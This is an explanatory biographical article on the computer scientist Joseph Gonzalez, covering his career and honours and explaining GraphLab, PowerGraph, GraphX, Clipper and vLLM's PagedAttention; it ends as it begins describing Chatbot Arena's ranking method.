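# Joseph Gonzalez: from GraphLab and Turi to Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab

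## Who is Joseph Gonzalez, and what posts and honours has he held?

Joseph E. Gonzalez is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who builds software for training and running machine learning models. He became known for GraphLab, a program for spreading machine learning over many processors, which he and several colleagues wrote while he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. The project grew into a company, Turi, which Apple bought in 2016. At Berkeley he has worked on tools for data analysis and large language models, and he helped start Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

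According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), Gonzalez has published over 100 papers, nearly all with several co-authors. Some are far from systems software, including papers on robots that untangle cables, neural networks that read electrocardiograms, and the carbon footprint of training. But most of the work he is known for is about how to make a large computation run fast on a lot of hardware.

### Machine learning systems in plain words

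A machine learning model is, in practice, a large file of numbers (its parameters) and a procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the outputs fit example data. A machine learning system is the software around the model. It divides the data or parameters among processors, moves results between them, and keeps the job running when a machine fails.

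Memory is one reason to use many machines. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, so it does not fit on a standard Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training the model takes several times more memory than storing it, because the software must also keep the intermediate results it uses to work out each adjustment. The other reason is time. A job that would take one processor 1,000 days would take 1,000 processors a single day if the work divided perfectly. It never does, because processors have to exchange results, fast ones wait for slow ones, and a careless design leaves much of the hardware idle.

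How well the work divides depends a good deal on the data. MapReduce, which was popular when Gonzalez was a student, splits the data into pieces, has each machine process its piece independently, and merges the results at the end. This works well for counting the words on a billion web pages. But Low, Gonzalez and colleagues (2012) argued in *Distributed GraphLab* that tools of this kind do not naturally or efficiently support many important machine learning algorithms. In film recommendation, for example, what a system should recommend to one viewer depends on what similar viewers liked, and its estimate of their tastes depends in turn on hers. No machine can finish its piece alone, and one pass over the data is not enough.

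Data like these form a graph, which in this field means a set of items, called vertices, and the links between them, called edges. On a social network, each user is a vertex, and an edge connects two users when one follows the other.

Serving means running a trained model to answer requests. Industry usually calls this "inference", but Gonzalez's doctoral thesis was about probabilistic inference, which means computing how likely various unknown quantities are given the known ones. In *Prediction Serving*, lecture slides from his years as an assistant professor, Gonzalez put the timescale of training at minutes to days and that of serving at about 10 milliseconds. Training software can run offline and process data in big batches, while serving software has to respond while someone waits, often under heavy load and with machines failing. He also marked serving as the less studied subject, and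 in a talk abstract, *The Design of Systems for Real-time Prediction Serving*, he observed that most machine learning software of the time dealt with training and ignored deployment.

Those figures are now out of date. The biggest models take weeks or months to train, and many are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM writes its answer a word or a piece of a word at a time, so a long reply can take many seconds, and serving has become a large expense of its own.

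### From Caltech to a Berkeley professorship

The dates of his career come mostly from his CV. Its heading gives 1 June 2021 as the last update, but the CV includes a promotion in July 2021 and papers from as late as 2023, so Gonzalez evidently kept adding entries without changing the heading. The CV does not include an award he won in 2023, so he probably last updated it earlier that year.

Gonzalez earned a bachelor's degree in computer science, with honours, from the California Institute of Technology in June 2006. As an undergraduate he worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on an algorithm for finding lines of sight across elevation maps, and at Microsoft, where he looked for signs of spam in the way people used MSN's search engine. He then studied in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, earning a master's degree in December 2009 and a doctorate in December 2012.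 Carlos Guestrin, a machine learning researcher who also co-authored the GraphLab papers, supervised his thesis, "Parallel and Distributed Algorithms and Systems for Probabilistic Reasoning". Gonzalez spent the summer of 2007 at AT&T Labs, where he built statistical models of DSL line quality, and the summer of 2011 at Yahoo! Research, where he worked on the next generation of GraphLab, for graphs drawn from social media and the web.

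He moved to Berkeley in January 2013 and was a postdoctoral researcher until July 2015 in the AMPLab, the computer systems laboratory where Apache Spark, a widely used program for processing data on clusters of machines, began as a research project. For most of that time he also worked at GraphLab Inc., later called Turi, which he co-founded in May 2013. He listed both positions in a 2014 conference biography, with the company first. Berkeley made him an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences in January 2016, about six months before Apple bought Turi, and an associate professor in July 2021.

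Berkeley probably promoted Gonzalez to full professor in 2023 or later, but the dated evidence does not narrow the date further. He was still an associate professor in the biography printed with a 2023 conference talk, *The Story of GraphLab* (Gonzalez and Low, 2023). Two undated pages list him simply as "Professor", RunLLM's *About*, from a company he co-founded, and AI Council's *Joseph Gonzalez*, from a conference at which he has spoken. That title alone does not establish that he was a full professor, since people use "professor" loosely. An older AI Council speaker page, *Joseph E. Gonzalez*, has "Associate Professor" in the heading and "a Professor in the EECS department" in the text.

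### Teaching and workshops

At Berkeley, Gonzalez led the development of Data 100, an undergraduate data science course that runs from cleaning and plotting data to hypothesis testing and machine learning. He teaches it to students from across the campus and reports that it routinely enrolls more than 1,000 a semester. He has also taught the introductory databases course (over 500 students) with Joseph Hellerstein, a Berkeley database researcher and another GraphLab co-author, and he runs a graduate seminar on machine learning systems. During the pandemic, he and Vik Singh, from industry, hosted an online class in which students voted on the questions to ask visiting technology executives. His CV lists 26 doctoral students and six postdocs. One former student, Vikram Sreekanti, is now chief executive of RunLLM.

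Much of Gonzalez's service outside the university was organising workshops. Machine learning and computer systems researchers have traditionally published at different conferences, which left people working on both without an obvious venue. In 2009 he organised and led a workshop on parallelism and massive datasets at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. He led another, "Big Learning", in 2011 and helped with its successors in 2012 and 2013. From 2015 to 2019 he co-organised workshops on learning systems, most of them at machine learning conferences, and in 2017 he launched one at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems. By 2018 the subject had its own conference, SysML (later MLSys), and he sat on its programme committee. It is hard to judge how much the workshops contributed to this, because many other people were moving in the same direction.

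### Honours and grants

Some of Gonzalez's honours went to him alone, some went to a team, and some are research funding. Short biographies tend to list them together in one sentence without distinguishing them.

Gonzalez's main individual honour as a professor is a 2019 CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science. CAREER awards are research grants for junior faculty, and his provided $450,648 for work on models and systems that make predictions efficiently. The other individual honours in his CV are mostly from his student days. Caltech gave him a Presidential Award, which paid tuition, for 2002 to 2006, and NASA gave him two awards in 2005, a Space Act Award and one from its Inventions and Contributions Board. In 2007 he won graduate fellowships from the NSF and AT&T Labs. Carnegie Mellon nominated his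 thesis for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) dissertation award in 2013, but his CV lists only the nomination.

The 2023 Test of Time Award from VLDB, a major database conference, is the team award that bears most directly on Gonzalez's own work. Each year a committee picks a paper from the conference held 10 to 12 years earlier and, according to VLDB, gives special weight to its effect in practice, for example on products and services. The 2023 prize went to the 2012 paper "Distributed GraphLab", by Yucheng Low, Gonzalez, Aapo Kyrola, Danny Bickson, Guestrin and Hellerstein. Low and Gonzalez gave the award talk together, and in the printed version they called GraphLab "a team effort" and thanked the other four, along with Haijie Gu, a colleague who worked on the later PowerGraph. The award is good evidence that the work lasted, and Gonzalez was plainly near the centre of it,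 though he was not the paper's first author.

The 2022 Systems Award of SIGMOD, the ACM's group for data management research, is much less informative about Gonzalez because he shared it with 31 others. It honoured Apache Spark, and SIGMOD Record's *SIGMOD Officers, Committees, and Awardees* (2025) lists the recipients alphabetically. Apache Spark (2022) credited the achievement to the project's whole community in its announcement. Some recipients had worked on Spark from the start. UChicago Data Science Institute's *DSI Faculty Co-Director Michael Franklin Part of SIGMOD Award-Winning Team* notes that Franklin co-wrote the original Spark paper in 2010, when Gonzalez was still a student in Pittsburgh. Gonzalez's best-documented contribution is GraphX, the part of Spark that handles graphs. He was also one of 14 authors of a general account of Spark in 2016. The award establishes that he contributed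 to an important piece of software, but one has to look at GraphX itself to judge how much.

The "NSF Expedition Award" in Gonzalez's biographies is a research grant of $9,999,999 over five years from 2018. It funded "Secure, Real-Time Decisions on Live Data", a project at the RISELab, the AMPLab's successor. Gonzalez was a co-investigator. The principal investigator was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, according to the NSF's announcement, reprinted in EMSNow's *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing*. The NSF made three such awards that year and described them as its largest single investments in the field. Winning one is a distinction for a laboratory, but it seems a stretch to count it as a personal honour for each investigator. Gonzalez also received a research grant from the Okawa Foundation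 in 2018 for his work on software for managing machine learning models throughout their life cycle; he does not give the amount.

The biographies pay less attention to other grants that were bigger than the CAREER award. Gonzalez was a co-investigator on a four-year, $3.8 million Defense Department project on automatic model discovery that began in 2017, and on a $2 million NSF project on robots that run some of their computing on other machines. He also lists gifts to the RISELab of roughly $5 million a year from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba. Over five years, that comes to about two and a half times the Expedition grant.

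The VLDB prize appears to be his most recent honour. His newer AI Council biography lists no later honour, VLDB gave its Test of Time awards for 2024, 2025 and 2026 to other people, and he is not among the SIGMOD Systems Award winners for 2023 to 2025.

### His title at the Sky Computing Lab

The Sky Computing Lab followed the RISELab, and published accounts differ on who runs it. Gonzalez's CV calls him a "founding member" of both labs. His 2023 VLDB biography calls him "co-director" of both, and AI Council uses the same title. RunLLM calls him "Director of Sky Computing Lab". But SiliconANGLE's news report *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (January 2026) names Stoica as director, and USENIX's 2023 biography *Ion Stoica* also describes him as leading the lab.

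Publicity may have influenced the titles on both sides. SiliconANGLE was covering the launch of a startup that Stoica had helped to found, and may have taken his title from his own publicity. RunLLM sells software partly on the standing of its founders, and whoever wrote its page may have dropped the "co-" by accident or because the result sounded better. Still, only that one undated company page calls Gonzalez *the* director, while two separate organisations, nearly three years apart, described Stoica as the lab's leader. Gonzalez could also be a co-director, since a laboratory can have a head and several people who help run it. The safest description is that Gonzalez is a founding member of the Sky Computing Lab and has served as a co-director, and that Stoica leads it.

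## What problem did GraphLab, PowerGraph and GraphX solve, and how?

GraphLab, PowerGraph and GraphX spread a computation over many processors when the result at each vertex of a graph depends on the results at its neighbours. Gonzalez came to this problem through his doctoral work on probabilistic inference.

### The thesis problem

In his thesis, *Parallel and Distributed Systems for Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gonzalez (2012) uses the example of estimating whether each user of a large social network is liberal or conservative. Judging each profile separately would be easy to divide among machines. But most people post little about politics, so their profiles reveal little about their views. The views of their friends, and of their friends' friends, also help. A better program therefore starts with a rough estimate for every user and repeatedly revises it using the estimates for that user's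 friends, until the estimates settle. Loopy belief propagation, one of the two inference methods in the thesis, works roughly like this. The other, Gibbs sampling, repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown quantity given the current values of the quantities connected to it.

Gonzalez proposed three design principles for running such methods in parallel. The first is to represent the dependencies as a graph with relatively few edges, so that each step involves only a vertex and its neighbours. The second is to work asynchronously, with each processor using the newest values available instead of waiting for the others to finish a round. The third is to schedule the work dynamically, concentrating on estimates that are still changing. In the social network, that might mean settling the estimates for trend-setters first, because many other estimates depend on them.

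Programs that recommend films or rank web pages have the same structure as probabilistic ones. Anyone who wrote such a program from scratch had to solve the same problems of locking, data placement and machine failure, and GraphLab was an attempt to solve them once, in a system that all these programs could share.

### GraphLab: shared data and locks

*GraphLab* (Low, Bickson and colleagues, 2010) presented the first version of the system, which ran on a single computer with 16 cores. The user writes a small program, later called a vertex-program, and GraphLab runs it at every vertex. The vertex-program can read and change the data on its own vertex, its edges and the neighbouring vertices. It can also add other vertices to a waiting list. GraphLab assigns vertices from the list to free processors and stops when the list is empty.

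PageRank, Google's method of scoring web pages by the links they receive, is the standard example:

new rank = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum, over all pages that link here, of (that page's rank ÷ its number of outgoing links)

Suppose two pages link to a third. One has rank 3 and two outgoing links, and the other has rank 0.4 and four outgoing links. They contribute 1.5 and 0.1, so the third page's new rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.6 = 1.51. This changes how much the third page contributes to the pages it links to, so they need new ranks as well.

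In GraphLab, a page's vertex-program reads the neighbours' ranks directly and puts other pages back on the waiting list only if the page's own rank has changed by more than a set threshold. This saves a lot of work. When Low and colleagues ran PageRank this way for their 2012 paper, most pages needed only one update and about 3% needed more than ten.

When processors share data, two of them may change the same value at once. GraphLab prevents this by guaranteeing serializability, which means that a parallel run always gives the same result as some run in which the vertex-programs took turns. For PageRank, a processor locks the page it is updating so that no other processor can read or change it, and locks the neighbours so that others can read but not change them. Two linked pages therefore never update at the same time. Processors take locks in a fixed order, so they cannot get stuck waiting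 for each other. GraphLab can also avoid locks by colouring the graph so that no two neighbours share a colour, then updating one colour at a time.

How much the guarantee matters depends on the algorithm. On Netflix film ratings, one version of the recommendation program became unstable when its updates were allowed to race. But in the 2010 tests, a method of fitting regressions still converged under the weakest locking rules, with only 0.5% higher loss, and Low and colleagues could not explain why.

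GraphLab's early speed results were striking, though some of the comparisons were loose. On a graph of 2 million noun phrases and contexts with 200 million edges, GraphLab finished a classification job in under 30 minutes on 16 processors. A similar program on Hadoop, the open-source version of MapReduce, took about 7.5 hours on an average of 95 processors. The Hadoop time came from colleagues by personal communication, so this was not a controlled experiment.

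In *GraphLab* (2011), Low, Gonzalez and colleagues then extended the system to 64 Amazon machines with 512 processors in all. The fuller 2012 paper reported that it ran 20 to 60 times faster than Hadoop. Much of the difference came from the copying of data in the Hadoop program, which wrote one user's data out 100 times to pass it to the 100 films she had rated.

GraphLab did less well against hand-written programs that used MPI, a standard library for sending messages between machines. It was faster than the MPI program for film recommendation but clearly slower than the one for noun phrases. On the noun-phrase task, using 16 times as many machines made GraphLab only three times faster, because the job involved little arithmetic and a lot of communication.

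Low is the first author of all three GraphLab papers, and the acknowledgments in Gonzalez's thesis support that order. Gonzalez writes that he did much of the work with Low, who helped formulate the design, build the systems and lead the team. He credits Bickson with building the user community, Kyrola with simplifying the system, and Hellerstein with helping present it to systems researchers.

### Pregel, and the trouble with hubs

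Google's Pregel, published in 2010, handles the same kind of problem without shared data. It works in synchronised rounds, in which every active vertex reads the messages its neighbours sent in the previous round, updates itself and sends new messages. No vertex starts the next round until all have finished. This is much easier to reason about than locks, but every round takes as long as the slowest machine needs. A page also cannot look up a neighbour's rank, so even pages whose ranks have settled may have to keep sending them.

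Pregel and GraphLab both ran each vertex-program entirely on one machine, which works when every vertex has a modest number of edges but is a weakness on power-law graphs. In these graphs, the number of vertices with *d* edges falls off roughly as 1/*d*², leaving a few hubs with enormous numbers of edges. Gonzalez, Low and colleagues found in *PowerGraph* that 1% of the vertices in the Twitter follower graph touch nearly half the edges.

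A celebrity's vertex can overload a single machine or exceed its memory. GraphLab had to lock all of the celebrity's neighbours, one after another, before updating the vertex, while Pregel might send a huge number of identical messages. Such a graph is also hard to cut into pieces with few edges between them, so both systems scattered the vertices at random. With *p* machines, the two ends of an edge then land on different machines with probability 1 − 1/*p*, which is about 97% for 32 machines.

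### PowerGraph: splitting the hubs

PowerGraph's solution was to divide a single vertex among several machines. This is possible because most vertex-programs break down into three steps, which for PageRank are:

- **Gather:** for each incoming link, take the other page's rank divided by its number of outgoing links, and add up the results.
- **Apply:** multiply the total by 0.85, add 0.15 and store the new rank.
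- **Scatter:** if the rank has changed enough, activate the pages this one links to.

Because the order of the additions in the gather step does not matter, four machines can each add up a quarter of a hub's links and pass on one subtotal. So PowerGraph assigns each edge to one machine and copies a vertex to every machine that holds any of its edges, an arrangement called a vertex-cut. One copy is the master and the others are mirrors. Each machine gathers over its own edges, the mirrors send their subtotals to the master, and the master computes the new value and sends it back to the mirrors. Then all the machines scatter in parallel.

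The amount of communication now depends on the number of copies, which the paper's Theorem 5.2 predicts for random placement. Take a vertex with *D* edges. Each edge misses a particular machine with probability 1 − 1/*p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*p*)^*D*. Otherwise the machine needs a copy. Adding this up over *p* machines gives:

expected copies = *p* × (1 − (1 − 1/*p*)^*D*)

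With 32 machines, a vertex can have at most 32 copies, however many edges it has. A vertex with 1,000 edges has about 32, whereas placing whole vertices at random would cut about 969 of its edges. A vertex with five edges gains little, with about 4.7 copies against 4.8 cut edges. The gain comes from vertices with many edges, and a power-law graph has enough of them to lower the average considerably. For ten million vertices and an exponent of 2, the formula gives an average of about 2.8 copies per vertex, against 9.8 cut edges.

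Greedy placement does better than random placement. As PowerGraph loads each edge, it looks for a machine that already has copies of both ends. If there is none, it picks a machine that has a copy of one end, favouring the end with more edges still to place. If neither end has a copy anywhere, it picks the least loaded machine. In the "coordinated" version the machines share a table of past placements, while in the "oblivious" version each machine uses only its own. Loading the Twitter graph took 59 seconds with random placement, 105 with oblivious and 239 with coordinated. Faster execution makes up for the extra loading time if the job runs for more than about 20 rounds of PageRank.

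This design makes PowerGraph less flexible. It can run an old GraphLab program by gathering all the neighbours' data into one list, but a hub's list grows with its number of neighbours, and most of the benefit is lost.

Gonzalez is the first author of the PowerGraph paper. He says Gu led the work on partitioning and representing the graph. Alex Smola, a machine learning researcher on Gonzalez's thesis committee, is not an author of the paper, but Gonzalez says he helped identify the hub problem and design the solution.

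### How fast was PowerGraph?

The first tests ran PageRank on artificial graphs of ten million vertices, using a cluster of eight machines. Google had not released Pregel, and the public imitations ran out of memory, so Gonzalez and colleagues used a system called Piccolo instead. PowerGraph was clearly the fastest on the graphs with the most hubs. Uneven workloads had little effect on PageRank's running times, which mostly followed the amount of data crossing the network. Coordinated placement improved PowerGraph's running time by a further 25 to 50%.

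The larger tests used real data on 64 Amazon machines. On the Twitter graph, with 41 million vertices and 1.4 billion edges, PowerGraph completed a round of PageRank in 3.6 seconds using 512 cores. Gonzalez and colleagues compared this with published times on similar graphs of 198 seconds for Hadoop, 97.4 for Spark and 36 for Twister. These comparisons overstate PowerGraph's advantage because the other systems used fewer cores; Spark used only 100. With a comparable number of cores, Gonzalez and colleagues put the advantage at three to eight times.

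The gap was wider for counting triangles (sets of three users who are all linked), which took PowerGraph 1.5 minutes and a Hadoop program on 1,636 machines 423 minutes. When sorting Wikipedia's words into topics, PowerGraph processed 110 million words a second, compared with 150 million for a system that Smola had helped build specifically for that task. The PowerGraph version needed only 200 lines of user code.

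The 3.6-second result, the best-known benchmark, came from PowerGraph's synchronous mode, which works in rounds much as Pregel does. It did not need the asynchronous approach of the thesis, though some problems do. In graph colouring, for instance, if every vertex picks a new colour at the same moment, neighbours can keep picking the same colour as each other forever.

### GraphX: the same ideas on Spark

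At Berkeley, Gonzalez turned to a different problem. Graph computation is usually only one step in a larger task. An analyst may have to build the graph from raw text, run PageRank and then combine the ranks with a table of users. Specialised graph systems handled only the middle step, so people had to move data between programs. Gonzalez, Xin and colleagues (2014) argued in *GraphX* that a general data-processing system could do the graph step nearly as well. They built GraphX as a library of about 2,500 lines of code on top of Spark.

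GraphX stores a graph as two tables, one of vertices and one of edges, so a round of PageRank consists of ordinary database operations. A join attaches to each link the rank of the page it comes from, a map calculates that link's contribution, and a group-by adds up the contributions for each destination. Like PowerGraph, GraphX splits the edges across machines using a vertex-cut. It also keeps a routing table that lists which machines need each vertex. When a rank changes, Spark sends it only to those machines, whose copies of the vertex serve the same purpose as PowerGraph's mirrors.

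GraphX's main gains were in convenience and reliability. Users could treat the same data as a graph or as tables without copying it. Spark also records how it produced each piece of data, so it can rebuild whatever a failed machine was holding. Earlier graph systems relied on periodic snapshots, which most users switched off because they slowed the job down. When the team killed one machine in the 11th of 20 rounds, GraphX recovered in less time than restarting the job would have taken.

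GraphX dropped asynchronous execution, one of the three principles of Gonzalez's thesis. He and his colleagues judged that its added complexity often cancelled out its gains.

The effect on speed was mixed. By then PowerGraph was part of GraphLab 2, so "GraphLab" in these comparisons means PowerGraph. On 16 Amazon machines, GraphX took about 1.7 times as long as GraphLab to run PageRank on the Twitter graph, largely because GraphLab's processes on the same machine could share memory. On a larger graph of British web pages, GraphX took a little over half as long as GraphLab. But the order of the data in that file happened to produce an unusually good vertex-cut, and Gonzalez and colleagues said they were not claiming that GraphX was fundamentally faster.

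Gonzalez says in his CV that he created the GraphX project. He is the paper's first author, followed by Reynold Xin, Ankur Dave, Daniel Crankshaw, Franklin and Stoica. Xin and Stoica were also at Databricks at the time.

### Could one thread do the same job?

GraphX ran only 3.5 times faster on 64 machines than on eight, and PowerGraph only 3.2 times faster. In *Scalability! But at what COST?*, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) asked whether the cluster was worth using at all. They defined a system's COST as the hardware it needs before it outperforms a competent single-threaded program, which uses one core. They wrote simple single-threaded programs, ran them on a high-end 2014 laptop, and compared their running times with the systems' published times for the same graphs.

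The table gives times in seconds for 20 rounds of PageRank and for finding connected components, the groups of vertices that can reach one another. The laptop read its data from disk.

| System | Cores | PageRank, Twitter | PageRank, UK web | Components, Twitter | Components, UK web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,759 | 1,784 | over 8,000 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 833 | 242 | 714 |
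| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 462 | 251 | 800 |
| Laptop, simple program | 1 | 300 | 651 | 153 | 417 |
| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 242 | 256 | 15 | 30 |

The improved PageRank program processes the edges in an order that uses the processor's cache better. With the Twitter graph in memory, it took 110 seconds, or 5.5 seconds a round, compared with PowerGraph's 3.6 seconds a round on 512 cores. McSherry and colleagues put GraphLab's COST for PageRank at 512 cores. GraphX's was unbounded, because no published configuration beat the single thread. Naiad, a rival system that all three critics had helped build, had a COST of 16 cores.

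The results for connected components are more damaging because they cast doubt on the programming model. In GraphLab and GraphX, each vertex repeatedly takes the smallest label among its neighbours until no label changes. The improved laptop program reads each edge once and merges the groups containing its two endpoints. This algorithm is much better, but it does not fit a model in which every vertex looks only at its neighbours.

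The criticism is sometimes stronger than the evidence supports. In a later talk abstract, *Scalability! But at What COST?*, McSherry said that each system was slower than a 10-to-15-line program on a laptop. Yet GraphLab was faster than the simple PageRank program on the Twitter graph, and GraphX was faster on the UK graph. The simple program beat them only after the edges were put in a better order, and the table leaves out the 179 seconds it took to reorder the Twitter graph.

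There are also some good arguments for clusters. The Twitter graph takes up less than 6 gigabytes in the critics' format, and a laptop can't handle graphs that are too large to fit on it. PageRank also does very little arithmetic per edge, which makes it close to a worst case for a system that has to move data between machines. In their 2012 tests on film recommendation, Low and colleagues estimated that GraphLab on 512 processors took about 12 times the theoretical minimum with a small model, but only 4.9 times with a larger one that needed more calculation. That is still a lot of overhead, but it suggests that the COST would be lower for heavier machine learning jobs, which McSherry and colleagues did not test.

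They accepted that a system can have good reasons for a high COST, such as working with other software or staying available when machines fail. This is a reasonable defence of GraphX, whose main selling point was that it worked inside Spark, but a weaker one of PowerGraph, which was supposed to be fast.

The laptop results do not show that distributing a graph computation is pointless. A blog's *Archive for the 'GraphX' Category* describes later work in which a system called timely dataflow ran 4 to 16 times faster than GraphX on the same hardware. If that is right, much of GraphX's poor performance came from software overhead that a better-engineered cluster program could have avoided.

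## What has he worked on in Berkeley's labs, and with whom?

GraphX, which came out of the AMPLab, was the first system Gonzalez built with Ion Stoica. The two have worked together ever since, through three successive labs. Their best-known later projects involve serving trained models and finding out which ones people prefer.

### Labs with an end date

Berkeley runs each of its computer systems labs for a planned term of about five years. Each lab gathers faculty from several fields around one theme, and when it closes, a new lab opens with a new theme. Stoica told VentureBeat in 2017 that the fixed term provides "a natural deadline" for checking whether a lab has met its goals.

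The AMPLab, which ran from 2011 to 2016, worked on analysing large datasets, where people could wait minutes or hours for an answer. The RISELab ("Real-time Intelligence with Secure Execution") opened in January 2017 to work on decisions that computers have to make in milliseconds, such as when to issue earthquake warnings or how to steer fleets of drones. BigDATAwire's *RISELab Takes Flight at UC Berkeley* (2017) names four directors: Stoica, Gonzalez, Joseph Hellerstein and Raluca Ada Popa, a security researcher. Gonzalez said the lab needed systems that could "continuously adapt their beliefs", a phrase that fairly describes the programs in his thesis.

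Eleven companies sponsored the RISELab at its launch, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei and Microsoft. The gifts recorded in Gonzalez's CV were roughly $5 million a year and came from a later, longer list of sponsors. Sponsors also planned to work with the directors and about 30 graduate students, and Intel wanted to see how its processors' security features could protect the lab's software.

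The Sky Computing Lab opened in 2022, also on a five-year plan. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider often get stuck with that provider, because moving the data and rewriting the software cost too much. The lab wants programs to run on any cloud, or several at once. It proposed a "broker", a program that would compare providers' prices and services and send each job to the most suitable one. vLLM, probably the best-known software from the lab, has little to do with running programs across clouds, so students' projects seem to follow a lab's theme only loosely.

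Paying for such labs has become harder. The venture capital firm Lightspeed (2025) put $500,000 into a partnership with the Sky Computing Lab, the lab's first formal partnership with a venture investor. One reason Lightspeed gave was a budget request that would cut the National Science Foundation's funding by an estimated 56%.

Berkeley already plans a successor to the Sky Computing Lab. In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, Andy Konwinski (2025) announced a grant to a forthcoming AI Systems Lab, to be led by Stoica, Gonzalez, Popa, the Spark creator Matei Zaharia and others. Konwinski has pledged $100 million to the Laude Institute, a new nonprofit for computer science research. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the institute will give the lab $3 million a year for five years, and the lab should open in 2027, when the Sky Computing Lab's five years run out. Stoica and Zaharia co-founded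 Databricks with Konwinski, and both advise the institute.

### Clipper: one front door for many models

Gonzalez was already giving talks on model serving in 2015. The group's first widely known serving system was Clipper, which his student Daniel Crankshaw led and presented at a conference in 2017.

Clipper sits between an application and its machine learning models. For example, a news site can recommend articles by sending a request to Clipper, which passes it to one or more models and returns a prediction. The site's code does not depend on which software trained the model, so developers can switch to a better model without rewriting it. Supporting each of five popular machine learning packages took fewer than 25 lines of code.

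Clipper also saves time by storing the answers to common requests and grouping the others into batches, which processors handle more efficiently than single requests. Bigger batches mean longer waits, so Clipper keeps adjusting the batch size to stay within a time limit. It can also combine several models, favour those that have recently done well, and answer without any model that is running late.

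Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Clipper* that their system responded within 20 milliseconds. Clipper was about as fast as Google's TensorFlow Serving, which was closely integrated with Google's own training software, so Clipper's advantage was its flexibility.

### vLLM: handing out memory in pages

Clipper's design suits a model that produces its whole answer in a single run. An LLM runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and the number of tokens isn't known in advance.

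In each layer of the model, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To work out the next token, the model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The comparison gives each token a weight, and the model takes the weighted average of the tokens' values. This procedure is called attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recalculating them every time.

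It takes up a lot of room. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the example of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. In each layer, a token has one key and one value, each with 5,120 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or about 800 kilobytes per token

A request that reaches the model's limit of 2,048 tokens therefore needs about 1.6 gigabytes. On a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, the parameters take up 26 gigabytes and the cache gets about 12, enough for seven requests of that length.

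Seven is a small number. The processor reads all the parameters from memory at each step, whether it is answering one person or thirty, so a server that fits more requests into memory produces more answers with little extra work.

Earlier serving systems wasted most of the cache. They kept each request's keys and values in one unbroken block, typically reserving enough space for the maximum length because the answer might be long. A conversation that ended after 400 tokens used about a fifth of its block, and no other request could use the rest. Blocks of different sizes also left gaps between them. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in these systems held actual keys and values.

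Their solution, PagedAttention, comes from operating systems, which have long given programs memory in small pages of equal size. vLLM, the serving system they built around it, uses pages that hold 16 tokens. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens:

1. vLLM assigns it three free pages, which can be anywhere in memory. The prompt fills two of them and half of the third.
2. A table records where each page is, so the attention program can read the scattered pages in the right order.
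3. The first eight tokens of the answer fill up the third page. vLLM assigns a fourth page only when there is another token to store.
4. When the answer is complete, all the pages become available to other requests.

A request now wastes at most 15 empty places, or about 12 megabytes, where the old method could waste more than a gigabyte.

Requests can also share pages. If a programmer asks for three versions of the same piece of code, all three can use one copy of the prompt's pages, and vLLM copies a page only when one version has to change it. The savings were largest for beam search, a method that keeps several candidate answers and drops the weaker ones. In one test, sharing cut beam search's memory use by 37.6% to 55.2%.

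If memory still runs out, vLLM pauses the newest requests. It either moves their pages to the computer's ordinary memory or deletes them and recalculates them later. Gonzalez's group had already combined both methods in POET, a system for training neural networks on very small devices. His student Shishir Patil was first author on the 2022 POET paper.

Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with similar delays. Orca, the closest rival, was not publicly available, so they wrote their own versions of it. On conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, vLLM sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of a version that always reserved memory for the maximum length, and 1.7 to 2.7 times the rate of a version that knew the length of every answer beforehand. The smaller gain is more impressive because no real system could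 know those lengths.

Paging made the attention step itself 20% to 26% slower, since it had to look up scattered pages. Paging also helped less when a much larger model served short requests on machines with plenty of spare memory, because computation was then the bottleneck.

vLLM is now standard equipment. Tyler Michael Smith, one of its core maintainers and an engineer at Red Hat, put its use at more than 500,000 graphics processors running around the clock in a 2026 talk, *Project Update*. That is the project's own figure, and the slides do not explain how anyone counted. The signs of interest from outside are easier to check. Rubinlake's *vLLM Probar* (2026) recorded about 93,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of September and more than 2,000 contributors. Futurum Group's *vLLM Becomes Production Infrastructure at PyTorch Conference 2026* (2026) lists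 Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and Huawei among the contributors' employers. Berkeley no longer runs the project alone, since the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body, has hosted it since May 2025. A startup, Inferact, sells services around it.

Gonzalez has kept working on systems for running LLMs. He co-authored SGLang, which his student Lianmin Zheng led, and Jenga, which extends vLLM's approach to models whose parts need different amounts of cache. *Beyond Storage* (2026) cites Jenga.

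### Chatbot Arena: ranking by vote

In March 2023, several of the same people released Vicuna, a free chatbot, and announced that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They had used GPT-4, another chatbot, as the judge. A month later they opened Chatbot Arena, where people judge the chatbots instead.

A visitor types any question and gets two answers, side by side, from models whose names are hidden. The visitor can pick a winner, call it a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes.

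A simple percentage of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every chatbot a score:

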